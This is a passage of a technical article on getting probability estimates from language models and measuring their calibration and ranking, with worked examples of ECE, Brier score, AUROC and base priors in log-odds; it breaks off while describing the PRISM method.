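# Calibration of language-model probability estimates and the choice of base prior

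## Probability estimates, base rates and log-odds

A probability estimate is a number between 0 and 1 that a forecaster attaches to an event, such as 0.2 for a stroke or 0.7 for a home win. Statisticians usually get these numbers by fitting a formula to records of past cases. In recent years, people have also asked large language models for them. These models, which underlie chat assistants such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A language model can return an estimate directly from a doctor's notes or a loan application, which makes it attractive where records are thin or nobody has built a statistical model. Judging whether to trust the estimate is harder, because estimates can be good in one respect and poor in another. For example, a set of estimates may rank riskier patients above safer ones and still be far too high for all of them.

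### Three ways to get a probability from a language model

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Before writing each token, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, which makes the probabilities positive and makes them add up to 1.

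The first way to get an estimate is to read it off these token probabilities. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) turned US census records into multiple-choice questions. Each prompt described one person and asked whether that person's income was (A) below or (B) above $50,000. The estimate was the probability of the letter for the higher income, divided by the two letters' combined probability. Models tend to favour an option because of its place in the list, so Cruz and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the two estimates.

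Token probabilities can serve as probability estimates for short answers from a fixed list, if the provider reveals them at all. According to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), most providers reveal only the few highest, and covering 300 airports by their three-letter codes would take 300 to 900 runs of the model. When the model answers freely, it can word the same answer in several ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the capital of France, where a model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so no single token's probability is the probability of the answer. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) points out that a token probability of 0.7 is an estimate of how often that token comes next in text. It is not a degree of belief in a proposition and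 need not behave like one.

The second way is to ask the model for a probability. In a separate run, Cruz and colleagues asked, "What is the probability that this person's yearly income is above $50,000?" and took the number the model wrote. This requires only access to a chat model, but the written numbers tend to cluster on certain values. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites earlier work in which models' written confidence fell mostly between 80 and 100% and was mostly a multiple of 5. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports fewer than 100 distinct values from models that write their probabilities out, so many cases in any large set will tie. The probabilities that an event will and will not happen should also add up to 1, but *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (Nan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites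 a finding that models can give conflicting answers to the two forms of the question.

The third way is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Nakkiran and colleagues did this for factual questions, using a second model to group answers with the same meaning. If 70% of the samples mean "Paris", the confidence in Paris is 70%. For base models, which have only learned to predict text, this confidence roughly matched accuracy. On questions where about 70% of the samples agreed, for example, about 70% of the majority answers were right. The match broke down after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, and also when the model reasoned step by step before answering. This seriously limits the method, since most people only use instruction-tuned models, often with reasoning switched on.

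When the answer is a single token with no reasoning before it, counting samples and reading token probabilities give nearly the same estimate, because each sample is a draw from those probabilities. The probability the model writes when asked for one can be quite different from both. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a target of 70% A and 30% B. The model described the split correctly in one call, but when asked for a single draw in each of 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, requested the answer "1" 49% of the time and got "0" in nearly every call. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger and more advanced models, including Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, still have this problem.

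These experiments give the model a distribution and check whether its answers follow it. They don't test forecasting, but they do show why a count of answers can mislead about a forecast. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 70% and may answer only yes or no will sensibly answer yes every time, so 100% of the answers are yes even though the estimate is still 70%. A result from one elicitation method is therefore weak evidence about another, and *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) accordingly treats the written number and the token probability as separate measurements, without assuming that they agree.

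### The probability of an event and confidence in an answer

Much of the research on language models and probability concerns how likely the model's own answer is to be correct, which is a different quantity from the chance of a stroke. For example, in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) gave 14 chat models multiple-choice exam questions and examined whether the token probability of the chosen letter was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Such questions have an answer key, so a model with complete knowledge could justifiably put nearly 100% on every answer.

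Many events, unlike exam questions with an answer key, remain uncertain however much a forecaster knows. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which no further training or context would justify any forecast but 50%. This uncertainty, which more information cannot remove, is called aleatoric; epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Income is partly like the coin when the forecaster has only the facts in a census record, because people with identical records earn different amounts. Even the best possible forecaster would have to give many intermediate probabilities. Cruz and colleagues found that the answer-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models were often near 0 or 1 anyway, a fault that could easily go unnoticed on an exam with an answer key.

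If a model gives a stroke a probability of p and then picks the likelier of "yes" and "no", its implied confidence in that answer is p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. A patient at 5% and a patient at 95% therefore get the same confidence, although they belong at opposite ends of a ranking by risk. A model's confidence could separate its right answers from its wrong ones very well, and this would not establish how well the model ranks patients. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found the two abilities highly correlated across prediction tasks, so results on one are some guide to the other, but each still needs to be checked separately.

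*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before kickoff. For each match, the models gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, and separately an overall confidence between 0 and 1. The match probabilities, averaged over the models, roughly agreed with how often the outcomes occurred, with deviations in several ranges. The outcome rated most likely occurred 49.8% of the time in the lowest confidence group and 73.1% in the highest. Forecasts with higher confidence were therefore right more often, but the confidence values were not calibrated probabilities of being right.

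### Calibration and discrimination

An estimate is calibrated when the probabilities agree with observed frequencies: of the events to which a forecaster gives 30%, about 30% happen. Formally, for every value r that the forecaster uses,

P(event happens | estimate = r) = r.

Discrimination, or ranking, is how well the estimates place events that happen above events that do not, regardless of the estimates' exact values. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing would score 0.5.

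Suppose 100 candidates stand in various elections and 30 of them win. A forecaster gives 10% to each eventual winner and 5% to each loser. This ranks the candidates perfectly, since every winner is above every loser, but the estimates are badly calibrated. Everyone at 10% won, nobody at 5% did, and the average estimate was 6.5% in a group where 30% won. A campaign donor who only wanted to know which candidates to back could still use the forecasts, but a bookmaker who set odds from them would lose money.

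A second forecaster gives all 100 candidates a 30% chance of winning. Exactly 30 of them win, so the forecast is calibrated, but it doesn't rank the candidates. Every comparison between a winner and a loser is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. Cruz and colleagues note more generally that a constant score equal to the average outcome is calibrated by definition. Neither calibration nor good ranking implies the other. The first forecaster's fault is also easier to fix. Once a few outcomes are known, anyone can see that this forecaster's 10% means "wins" and correct for it, whereas no adjustment of a constant can tell the candidates apart.

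Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, often nearer to the first. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had an OpenAI model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, estimate its own chance of settling open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. Its average estimate over 87 problems was 61.7%, but it solved only 9 of them, or 10.3%. The estimates still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 2 of the 42 problems with estimates in the fifties and 3 of the 8 with estimates in the eighties. Nine successes are too few for firm conclusions, and the study doesn't cover estimates below 50% because the model chose only problems it gave itself at least that chance of solving. The study also concerns the model's estimates of its own success, which are closer to confidence in an answer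 than to an estimate of someone's risk of a stroke.

The method of elicitation affects calibration and discrimination unequally. In the income task of Cruz and colleagues, GPT-4o mini had an average gap between estimate and frequency of 0.24 when they read the token probabilities and 0.05 when the model wrote a number. Its AUROC worsened slightly, from 0.85 to 0.83. The gap shrank much less for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, from 0.27 to 0.25.

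### Base rates, log-odds and Bayes' rule

Calibration is always relative to a population. An estimate that fits the patients of a stroke clinic will be too high for the general public, so Cruz and colleagues told each model in the prompt that the person came from a survey of US residents in 2018. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of cases in a stated population in which the event happens. The base prior is the probability a forecaster assigns before considering the details of the individual case.

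A base prior is chosen by the forecaster, whereas a base rate can be counted. They are easy to confuse because a sensible forecaster will often use the base rate as the base prior. The choice can also be a bad one, since the prior may come from the wrong population or have no clear basis. With a language model the choice is hidden as well, because the model writes one number for the whole case. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* provides some evidence that the choice matters. Instructing models to use a prior of 0.5, the true base rate in the test, improved calibration somewhat, though training them specifically to give good probabilities improved it much more.

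Converting a probability to log-odds makes it easier to separate the prior from the rest of the estimate. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
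| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

Equal steps in probability are unequal steps here. Going from 50% to 60% takes 0.41, while going from 1% to 2% takes 0.70, because the second step roughly doubles the odds. (Machine-learning papers also use "logit" for the raw token scores. In a question with two answer letters the two senses meet, since the log-odds between the letters is the difference of their raw scores.)

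Bayes' rule gives the probability of a cause after one has seen some evidence. In odds form it is a multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | event) / P(evidence | no event).

Suppose 1% of the people at a screening have a disease, and the test is positive for 90% of those with the disease and 9% of those without it. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the first of these two rates divided by the second, 90 / 9 = 10. Multiplying the odds before the test, 1 to 99, by this ratio gives odds of 10 to 99 after a positive result, which is a probability of 10 / 109, or about 9%. Counting people gives the same answer. Among 10,000 people screened, 90 of the 100 with the disease test positive, and so do 891 of the 9,900 without it, so 90 of the 981 positive results are true cases.

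Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log-odds after = base logit + evidence weight.

The base logit is the base prior written in log-odds, here −4.60. The evidence weight is how far a piece of information moves the estimate, here log 10 = 2.30. They add up to about −2.29, which is again 9%. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the same positive result has the same weight but gives a probability of 71%. A second positive test adds another 2.30 if the tests are independent, meaning that the first result does not help predict the second, either among people with the disease or among people without it. In the screening example, that would raise the probability to about 50%. If both tests used one contaminated sample, adding both weights would count the same evidence twice.

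Nan and colleagues build their method, PRISM, on a sum of this form. To estimate stroke risk, for example, they ask a model for a person's risk with and without one fact, such as an age of 79, and take the difference in log-odds. They average that difference over varying sets of other facts, repeat this for each fact, and add the results to a base logit. The base logit comes from outside the model where possible, for instance from the average prevalence of stroke. Where no figure is available, they set it to 0, which means a prior of 50%. They argue that a model's comparison of two cases holds up even though a single estimate may be inexact. However, models' written estimates are sometimes already close to right, as GPT-4o mini's were on income and the seven models' roughly were on football.

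One approach uses the probability the model states, assuming it already combines a reasonable prior with the evidence. The opposing approach uses only the model's ranking of the cases and sets the prior from another source.

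## How calibration and ranking are measured

Choosing between the two approaches requires measuring the level of a model's probabilities separately from its ranking of the cases. The usual measures need only an estimate and an outcome for each case. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about calibration metrics and adds that researchers often introduce new models and benchmarks without measuring calibration.

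One small example illustrates most of the measures. Suppose a model estimates the risk of default for each of 20 loan applicants, 6 of whom later default, so the base rate is 30%.

| Estimate | Applicants | Defaults | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% |

Higher estimates go with more defaults, but all three values are too high.

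### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To draw a reliability diagram, the analyst sorts the cases into bins of similar estimates and plots one point per bin, with the mean estimate on the horizontal axis and the share of cases in which the event occurred on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean that the estimates are too high, as in the loan example, where the points are (20%, 10%), (50%, 40%) and (80%, 60%). Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises against placing the points at the centre of each bin, because the estimates may be bunched at one end of it. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace the idea to tables that meteorologists drew up around 1920.

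Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its number of cases:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |mean estimate in bin k − observed frequency in bin k|.

Here n_k is the number of cases in bin k and N is the total number. For the loans, this is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points.

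The absolute value removes the direction of the error, so estimates that are too low could also produce an ECE of 0.125. ECE also ignores ranking, which is why *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROC beside it. Errors for different groups of people can also cancel. If a model gives 20% to equal numbers of men and women whose true rates are 10% and 30%, the point lies on the diagonal. Lane describes a "grouping diagram" that splits each bin into two groups chosen to differ as much as possible, but it requires data on individual cases and few people use it.

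The bins can have equal width (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) or hold equal numbers of cases. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) treats both as standard. The choice matters for rare events. If every patient's estimated stroke risk is below 10%, ten equal-width bins put everyone in one bin, and ECE is only the gap between the mean estimate and the base rate. Ten equal-count bins would still separate the lower estimates from the higher ones.

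The number of bins can matter even more. Suppose 50 of 100 events happen, and a forecaster gives 49% to each event that happens and 51% to each that doesn't. Ten equal-width bins have a boundary at 50%, so all the events in the lower bin happened and none in the upper bin did, which gives an ECE of 0.51. Eleven equal-width bins put all 100 events in the middle bin, where the mean estimate and the observed frequency are both 50%, so ECE is 0. The case is contrived, but neither value describes the estimates well. They are all within one percentage point of a calibrated constant forecast of 50%, but they rank every event that happened below every event that didn't.

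### Why a perfect forecaster has an ECE above zero

A forecaster who gives each of ten fair coin tosses a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated, but exactly five heads come up only about a quarter of the time, and the share of heads misses 50% by 12 percentage points on average. The average miss is 4 points for 100 tosses and 1.3 points for 1,000. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the absolute gaps across bins, so a bin that is too high by chance doesn't offset one that is too low. For a hundred calibrated forecasts close to 50%, the average ECE is therefore about 4 points with a single bin and about 12 points with ten bins of ten, though the forecasts are equally good in both cases.

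Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this effect on realistic data. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence values followed those of an image classifier, drew 200 cases, computed ECE with 15 equal-width bins, and repeated this a million times. ECE was systematically well above zero, even though the model's true calibration error was zero. Using fewer bins does not always help, because errors within a wide bin can cancel and make ECE too low. The researchers also found that the best number of bins grows with sample size, and that equal-count bins come closer to the true error than equal-width ones.

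The bias can also lead to wrong decisions. Roelofs and colleagues used calibration error to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers. Standard ECE led to the same choice as their reference, which came from curves fitted to the data, for only 3 of the 10. Their own variant did so for 7. It puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin and keeps adding bins as long as the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next.

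A null interval accounts for sampling error by giving the range of ECE values that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically produce on the same number of cases. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, used one to test panels of language-model "experts" that estimated how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. They assumed that each estimate was exactly right, drew random successes and failures at that rate, and recomputed ECE with the same bins. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the null interval.

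On two benchmarks, where each success rate came from 40 tasks, the interval's upper end was 3.7 to 4.8 percentage points, and every model's ECE fell inside the interval. On the third, CyberGym, with 1,507 tasks per rate, the upper end was 0.6 points, and every model's ECE was above it, at 2.1 to 4.5 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had an ECE of 4.1 points on Cybench, one of the small benchmarks, and 2.6 points on CyberGym. Only the CyberGym value, though smaller, is good evidence of miscalibration. A value inside the interval does not establish that a model is calibrated, because errors as large as those on CyberGym could easily go undetected with 40 tasks per rate.

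Another remedy is to use an estimator that, on average, understates the true calibration error. *A Variational Estimator for Lp Calibration Errors* (2026) does this by fitting a recalibration function on one part of the data and measuring how much it improves predictions on another part. A clearly positive estimate is therefore unlikely to come from the small-sample inflation that affects binned ECE.

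### Smooth ECE

Smooth ECE, the measure that Błasiok and Nakkiran propose, replaces the bins with a moving weighted average. At every point t between 0 and 1, it averages the differences between outcome and estimate, giving the most weight to cases with estimates near t. It then integrates the absolute value of this average over t:

smooth ECE = ∫ | (1/N) Σ K(t, p_i) (y_i − p_i) | dt.

Here p_i is the estimate for case i, y_i is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and K is a bell curve, folded back at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside that range. A wider curve averages over more cases and gives a smaller error. Błasiok and Nakkiran use the width that equals the resulting error, so the user does not have to choose one.

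In the example with estimates of 49% and 51%, the positive and negative differences overlap almost completely, and smooth ECE is about 0.06. Moving every estimate to 50%, a change of one percentage point, would lower smooth ECE to 0 and ordinary ECE with ten bins from 0.51 to 0. On one of Błasiok and Nakkiran's data sets, ECE with 15 bins was 0.161 and smooth ECE was 0.138 ± 0.016. They prove that when smooth ECE is small, small changes to the estimates are enough to make them calibrated. Like ordinary ECE, smooth ECE doesn't show the direction of the error or measure ranking.

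### Mean estimate, calibration intercept and slope

The simplest check of whether estimates are too high or too low on average is the mean estimate minus the base rate, which medical statisticians call calibration-in-the-large. The loan model's mean estimate is 42.5% and the base rate is 30%, so its estimates average 12.5 points too high. This equals the ECE because every bin errs in the same direction. The check needs no bins and shows the direction of the error, but opposite errors cancel. Suppose half the applicants have a true risk of 10% and an estimate of 20%, while the other half have a true risk of 50% and an estimate of 40%. The mean estimate and the base rate are both 30%, so the difference is zero even though every estimate is off by 10 points.

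The calibration intercept expresses the same kind of error in log-odds. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* defines it by fitting one number, a, to known outcomes:

logit P(event) = a + logit(estimate).

The fitted a is the constant that makes the mean estimate equal the base rate when added to the log-odds of every estimate. It is 0 if the mean estimate already equals the base rate and negative if the estimates are too high on average. For the loans it is −0.73, which roughly halves the odds and turns estimates of 20%, 50% and 80% into 11%, 33% and 66%. These are close to the observed frequencies of 10%, 40% and 60%, given the small sample.

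The calibration slope, c, comes from fitting a second number as well:

logit P(event) = a + c × logit(estimate).

A slope below 1 means that the estimates are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough. For instance, if half the cases get estimates of 10% and half get 90%, and the events happen 25% and 75% of the time respectively, the slope is 0.5. The loan model's slope is 0.93, with an intercept of −0.72, so almost all of its error is in the overall level of its estimates. Some papers, including *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, take the intercept from this fit, while others fix the slope at 1 first. The two intercepts are nearly equal for the loan model, but they can differ widely when the slope is far from 1.

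The slope does not measure whether a model's probabilities are too high or too low overall. If a model overstates the odds of every event fourfold, its slope is still 1. Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, reviewed 33 papers that tested medical prediction models and found that 17 used the slope as their only measure of calibration. A wrong base prior could have gone undetected in any of those 17. The intercept and slope together describe only a straight line in log-odds, so it may take a reliability diagram to show that a model is right at both ends and wrong in the middle.

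### Brier score and log score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between estimate and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)².

It runs from 0, for a forecaster who is always certain and right, to 1, for one who is always certain and wrong. The loan model scores 0.1825.

The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating what they believe. Someone who believes the probability is q but states p expects a score of

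q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p = q. ECE is not proper, since a forecaster with detailed knowledge of every case could still reach zero by stating the base rate each time.

By the same algebra, a forecaster who always states c when the base rate is b gets a Brier score of b(1 − b) + (c − b)². Always stating the base rate therefore scores b(1 − b), which is 0.25 when half the events happen, 0.21 for the loans, and 0.0099 for a disease that 1% of people have. A Brier score means very little without the base rate. A score of 0.05 would be excellent for evenly balanced elections, but for the disease it is five times worse than writing "1%" for everyone.

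*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) compares forecasting agents with a constant forecast of 50%, which always scores 0.25. On 287 questions about real events, the best of eight models reduced that error by only about 31%, even with access to news and web search. This baseline is lenient unless half the questions resolve "yes", because always forecasting the actual base rate would give a score below 0.25.

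The Murphy decomposition splits the Brier score into a part for calibration, a part for telling cases apart, and a part that depends only on the base rate. Group the cases by their stated value. Let group k hold a share w_k of the cases, with estimate p_k and observed frequency o_k. Its mean squared error is

o_k(1 − p_k)² + (1 − o_k)p_k² = (p_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k).

Averaging the first term over the groups gives the reliability term, Σ w_k(p_k − o_k)². The second averages to b − Σ w_k o_k², because the observed frequencies average to the base rate. The spread of the observed frequencies around the base rate is Σ w_k(o_k − b)² = Σ w_k o_k² − b². Substituting this gives b(1 − b) − Σ w_k(o_k − b)², and so

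Brier = Σ w_k(p_k − o_k)² − Σ w_k(o_k − b)² + b(1 − b)
= reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability penalizes miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution rewards sorting cases into groups with different observed frequencies. Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the base rate. For the loans, reliability − resolution + uncertainty is 0.0175 − 0.045 + 0.21 = 0.1825. The sum is exact when every case in a group has the same estimate, but bins that mix different estimates add small correction terms.

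Lorenz and Fritz report the decomposition for GPT-5.1 over all three of their benchmarks as 0.006 − 0.040 + 0.163 = 0.129. A constant forecast at the overall success rate would have scored 0.163. The model's estimates improved on this by 0.034, or about a fifth, and perfect calibration would have improved the score by only another 0.006. About 95% of the 36,661 task results come from CyberGym, so the pooled figures largely describe that benchmark. All tasks in a group for which the panel gave a success rate shared one estimate, so the resolution term covers only differences between groups and doesn't measure whether the model could pick out the harder tasks within a group.

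The log score is the average of −ln(probability given to what happened), and it too is strictly proper. The loan model scores 0.549, against 0.611 for a constant forecast of 30%. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalizes confident mistakes. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the log score for that case is 4.6, and after a forecast of 0.01% it is 9.2, while the Brier score is close to 1 both times. A forecast of 0% for an event that happens makes the log score infinite, so testers who use it with language models usually have to keep the estimates slightly above 0 and below 1.

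Both scores combine calibration with the ability to tell cases apart, so the total is a poor guide to which of the two needs improvement. Wang and colleagues also report expected calibration error (ECE) because a forecaster that separates "yes" from "no" events well can get a good Brier score and still be overconfident.

### AUROC, AUPRC and best F1

Medical researchers call AUROC the C-statistic. They compute it by counting pairs, as *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* describes. Pairing each of the 6 defaulters with each of the 14 other applicants gives 84 pairs. The defaulter has the higher estimate in 54 pairs and the lower estimate in 9, and the two estimates are tied in 21. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (54 + 10.5) / 84 = 0.77.

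*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) sets out an equivalent calculation that gives AUROC its name. It flags every case at or above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of events flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of non-events flagged. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC does not detect errors in the level of the estimates. It also counts all parts of the ranking, which can mislead a hospital that has room to treat only the top 1%.

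AUPRC uses precision, the share of flagged cases that are events, and recall, the share of events that are flagged. Among 20 loan applicants, 6 of whom default, a threshold of 80% flags 5 applicants, including 3 who default, so precision is 60% and recall is 50%. At a threshold of 50%, precision is 50% and recall is 83%. A threshold of 20% flags everyone, so precision is 30% and recall is 100%. Weighting each precision by the recall gained at that step gives an AUPRC of 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.333 × 0.50 + 0.167 × 0.30 = 0.52.

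A random ranking has an AUPRC of about the base rate, here 0.30, so AUPRC, like the Brier score, must be compared with a reference value. AUPRC also changes with the share of cases that are events. A threshold that flags 80% of events and 10% of non-events has a precision of 89% when half the cases are events, but only 30% when 5% are. The ROC curve is the same in both populations because it plots only the true and false positive rates, which don't change.

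The F1 score combines the two quantities at one threshold:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For the loans, F1 is 0.55 at a threshold of 80%, 0.63 at 50% and 0.46 at 20%, so the best F1 over all thresholds is 0.63. The best F1 is also a ranking measure. If the model halved all its estimates to 10%, 25% and 40%, the best threshold would move to 25% and the best F1 would still be 0.63. With the threshold fixed at 50%, the halved estimates would flag nobody. The best F1 somewhat overstates performance, because the tester picks the threshold after seeing the outcomes, while someone using the model on new cases would have to pick it beforehand.

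### Few stated values and many ties

The confidence numbers that models write can cluster heavily on a few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked six models for their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100, and each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. Each model's three most common values covered more than 78% of its answers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, used just eight values when labelling film-review sentences as positive or negative, and gave more than half of its answers a confidence of exactly 95%.

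Each tie between an event and a non-event counts as only half a correctly ranked pair in AUROC. If half the events and half the non-events share one value, a quarter of all such pairs are tied and AUROC cannot exceed 0.875. ECE can miss the lost detail. A value of 95% may be right on average for a group that mixes cases whose true probabilities are 90% and 99%. ECE is then zero, and the loss appears only as lower resolution. Equal-count bins also stop working when one value covers half the cases, but the analyst can treat each value as its own bin.

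Ties also limit where a user can set the confidence threshold. With Qwen3-32B, discarding the least confident 23.6% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, the user had to discard 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between. Some software draws a straight line between such points, as if the thresholds between them existed. Merdjanovska and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of answers discarded, and used the area under the curve to compare five ways of getting a confidence value. Counting answers over four samples ranked first with straight lines, at 0.808, and last with steps, at 0.683. The researchers expect AUPRC to have a similar problem, so the calculation for the loans above uses steps.

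One remedy for tied confidence scores is to average over the digits the model could have written, weighted by their token probabilities. This produced at least 630 distinct values on each of four data sets, but average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE fell only from 0.235 to 0.234. Ties had limited the choice of threshold much more than they had hurt the average ranking. The larger problem was that the model's confidence only weakly predicted its errors.

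### Auditing a model that hides its probabilities

All of these measures require the estimates, which is a problem when a provider hides the token probabilities. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check the calibration of hidden probabilities with one yes-or-no answer per case.

The method uses logit bias, a setting that lets users add a constant to a token's raw score. Suppose the model must answer A for "yes" or B for "no", and random sampling is switched off so that it always gives the letter with the higher score. Without any bias, it answers A when its probability for A is at least 50%. If 1.39, the log-odds of 80%, is subtracted from A's score, the model answers A only when its original probability for A was at least 80%. Asking about the same case repeatedly with different biases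 could narrow down its probability, but this takes more queries. Plaud and colleagues ask about each case once.

One way to estimate calibration error without knowing the exact probability given to each case is to divide the cases at random into groups, give each group its own threshold, and record whether each probability is at or above it. Suppose two groups have 100 cases each. In the group with a 60% threshold, 50 cases are at or above it, and 30 of those are events. In the group with an 80% threshold, 20 cases are at or above it, and 15 of those are events. By subtraction, about 30 in every 100 cases have probabilities between 60% and 80%, and about 15 of those are events, a frequency of 50%. The middle of that range is 70%, so the probabilities in it are about 20 points too high, which adds about 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 to the calibration error.

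The Brier score can be estimated just by comparing the model's probability in each case with a random threshold T, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The case scores 2(1 − T) if the event happened and the probability was below T, 2T if the event did not happen and the probability was at least T, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over thresholds, this score equals the squared error. For example, if the event happened and the model's hidden probability was 70%, the average is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. A similar formula works for the log score, but the estimate becomes very noisy when the model makes many confident mistakes, so Plaud and colleagues draw more of the thresholds near 0 and 1.

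The method needs a larger sample when the model's probabilities are hidden. According to the paper's upper bounds, which its simulations matched, cutting the mean squared error of the calibration estimate to a tenth takes about 32 times as many cases when the probabilities are visible and about 316 times as many when they are hidden. The tests used yes-or-no questions and exam questions on four small open models, whose real probabilities could be looked up. Recovering the probabilities by repeated questioning took four to five queries per case to match the method's accuracy.

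They also used the answers to recalibrate the models by temperature scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of every estimate by one fitted number. This achieved over 98% of the improvement possible with visible probabilities. Temperature scaling leaves an estimate of 50% unchanged, so it can't correct a wrong base prior. But their proof extends to other increasing adjustments, which would include adding a constant to the log-odds.

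The main obstacle to the audit is access. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers no longer let users bias the scores, perhaps because researchers had used the setting to work out details of the models' design. The audit also covers only the token probabilities of a two-way answer, not probabilities the model writes out as numbers.

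### Which measures reveal a wrong shared prior

A wrong base prior shared by all cases shifts the log-odds of every estimate by the same amount, so the estimates keep their order.

| Measure | What it detects | Does a wrong shared prior show up? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability diagram | Where on the scale estimates are too high or too low | Yes, the points move to one side of the diagonal |
| ECE | Average size of the calibration error, given the bins | Yes, but without its direction |
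| Smooth ECE | The same, without bins | Yes, but without its direction |
| Mean estimate minus base rate | Error in the overall level | Yes, with its direction |
| Calibration intercept (slope fixed at 1) | Error in the overall level, in log-odds | Yes, with its direction and size |
| Calibration slope | Estimates too extreme or too cautious | No |
| Brier score | Calibration and resolution together | Yes, in the reliability term |
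| Log score | The same, with heavy penalties for confident mistakes | Yes, mixed with other errors |
| AUROC | Ranking over all pairs | No |
| AUPRC | Ranking, mainly among the highest estimates | No, on the same test set |
| Best F1 over all thresholds | Ranking at the most favourable threshold | No, unless the threshold is fixed in advance |

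## How a change of base prior affects calibration and ranking

Changing a shared base prior can greatly affect calibration but does not affect AUROC. PRISM, the method of Nan and colleagues described earlier, is a convenient example because it keeps the base logit separate from the evidence about each case, so a user can replace the base logit without changing anything else.

### How PRISM builds an estimate

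PRISM stands for Probability Reconstruction via Shapley Measures. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Each member gets the average amount the winnings rise when they join, taken over all the orders in which the team could form. In PRISM, the members are facts about a case, called factors, and the winnings are the log-odds of the event.

To find the contribution of one factor, such as an age of 79 in a stroke case, PRISM repeats these steps:

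1. Put all the factors in a random order and keep those that come before age. These form the background set.
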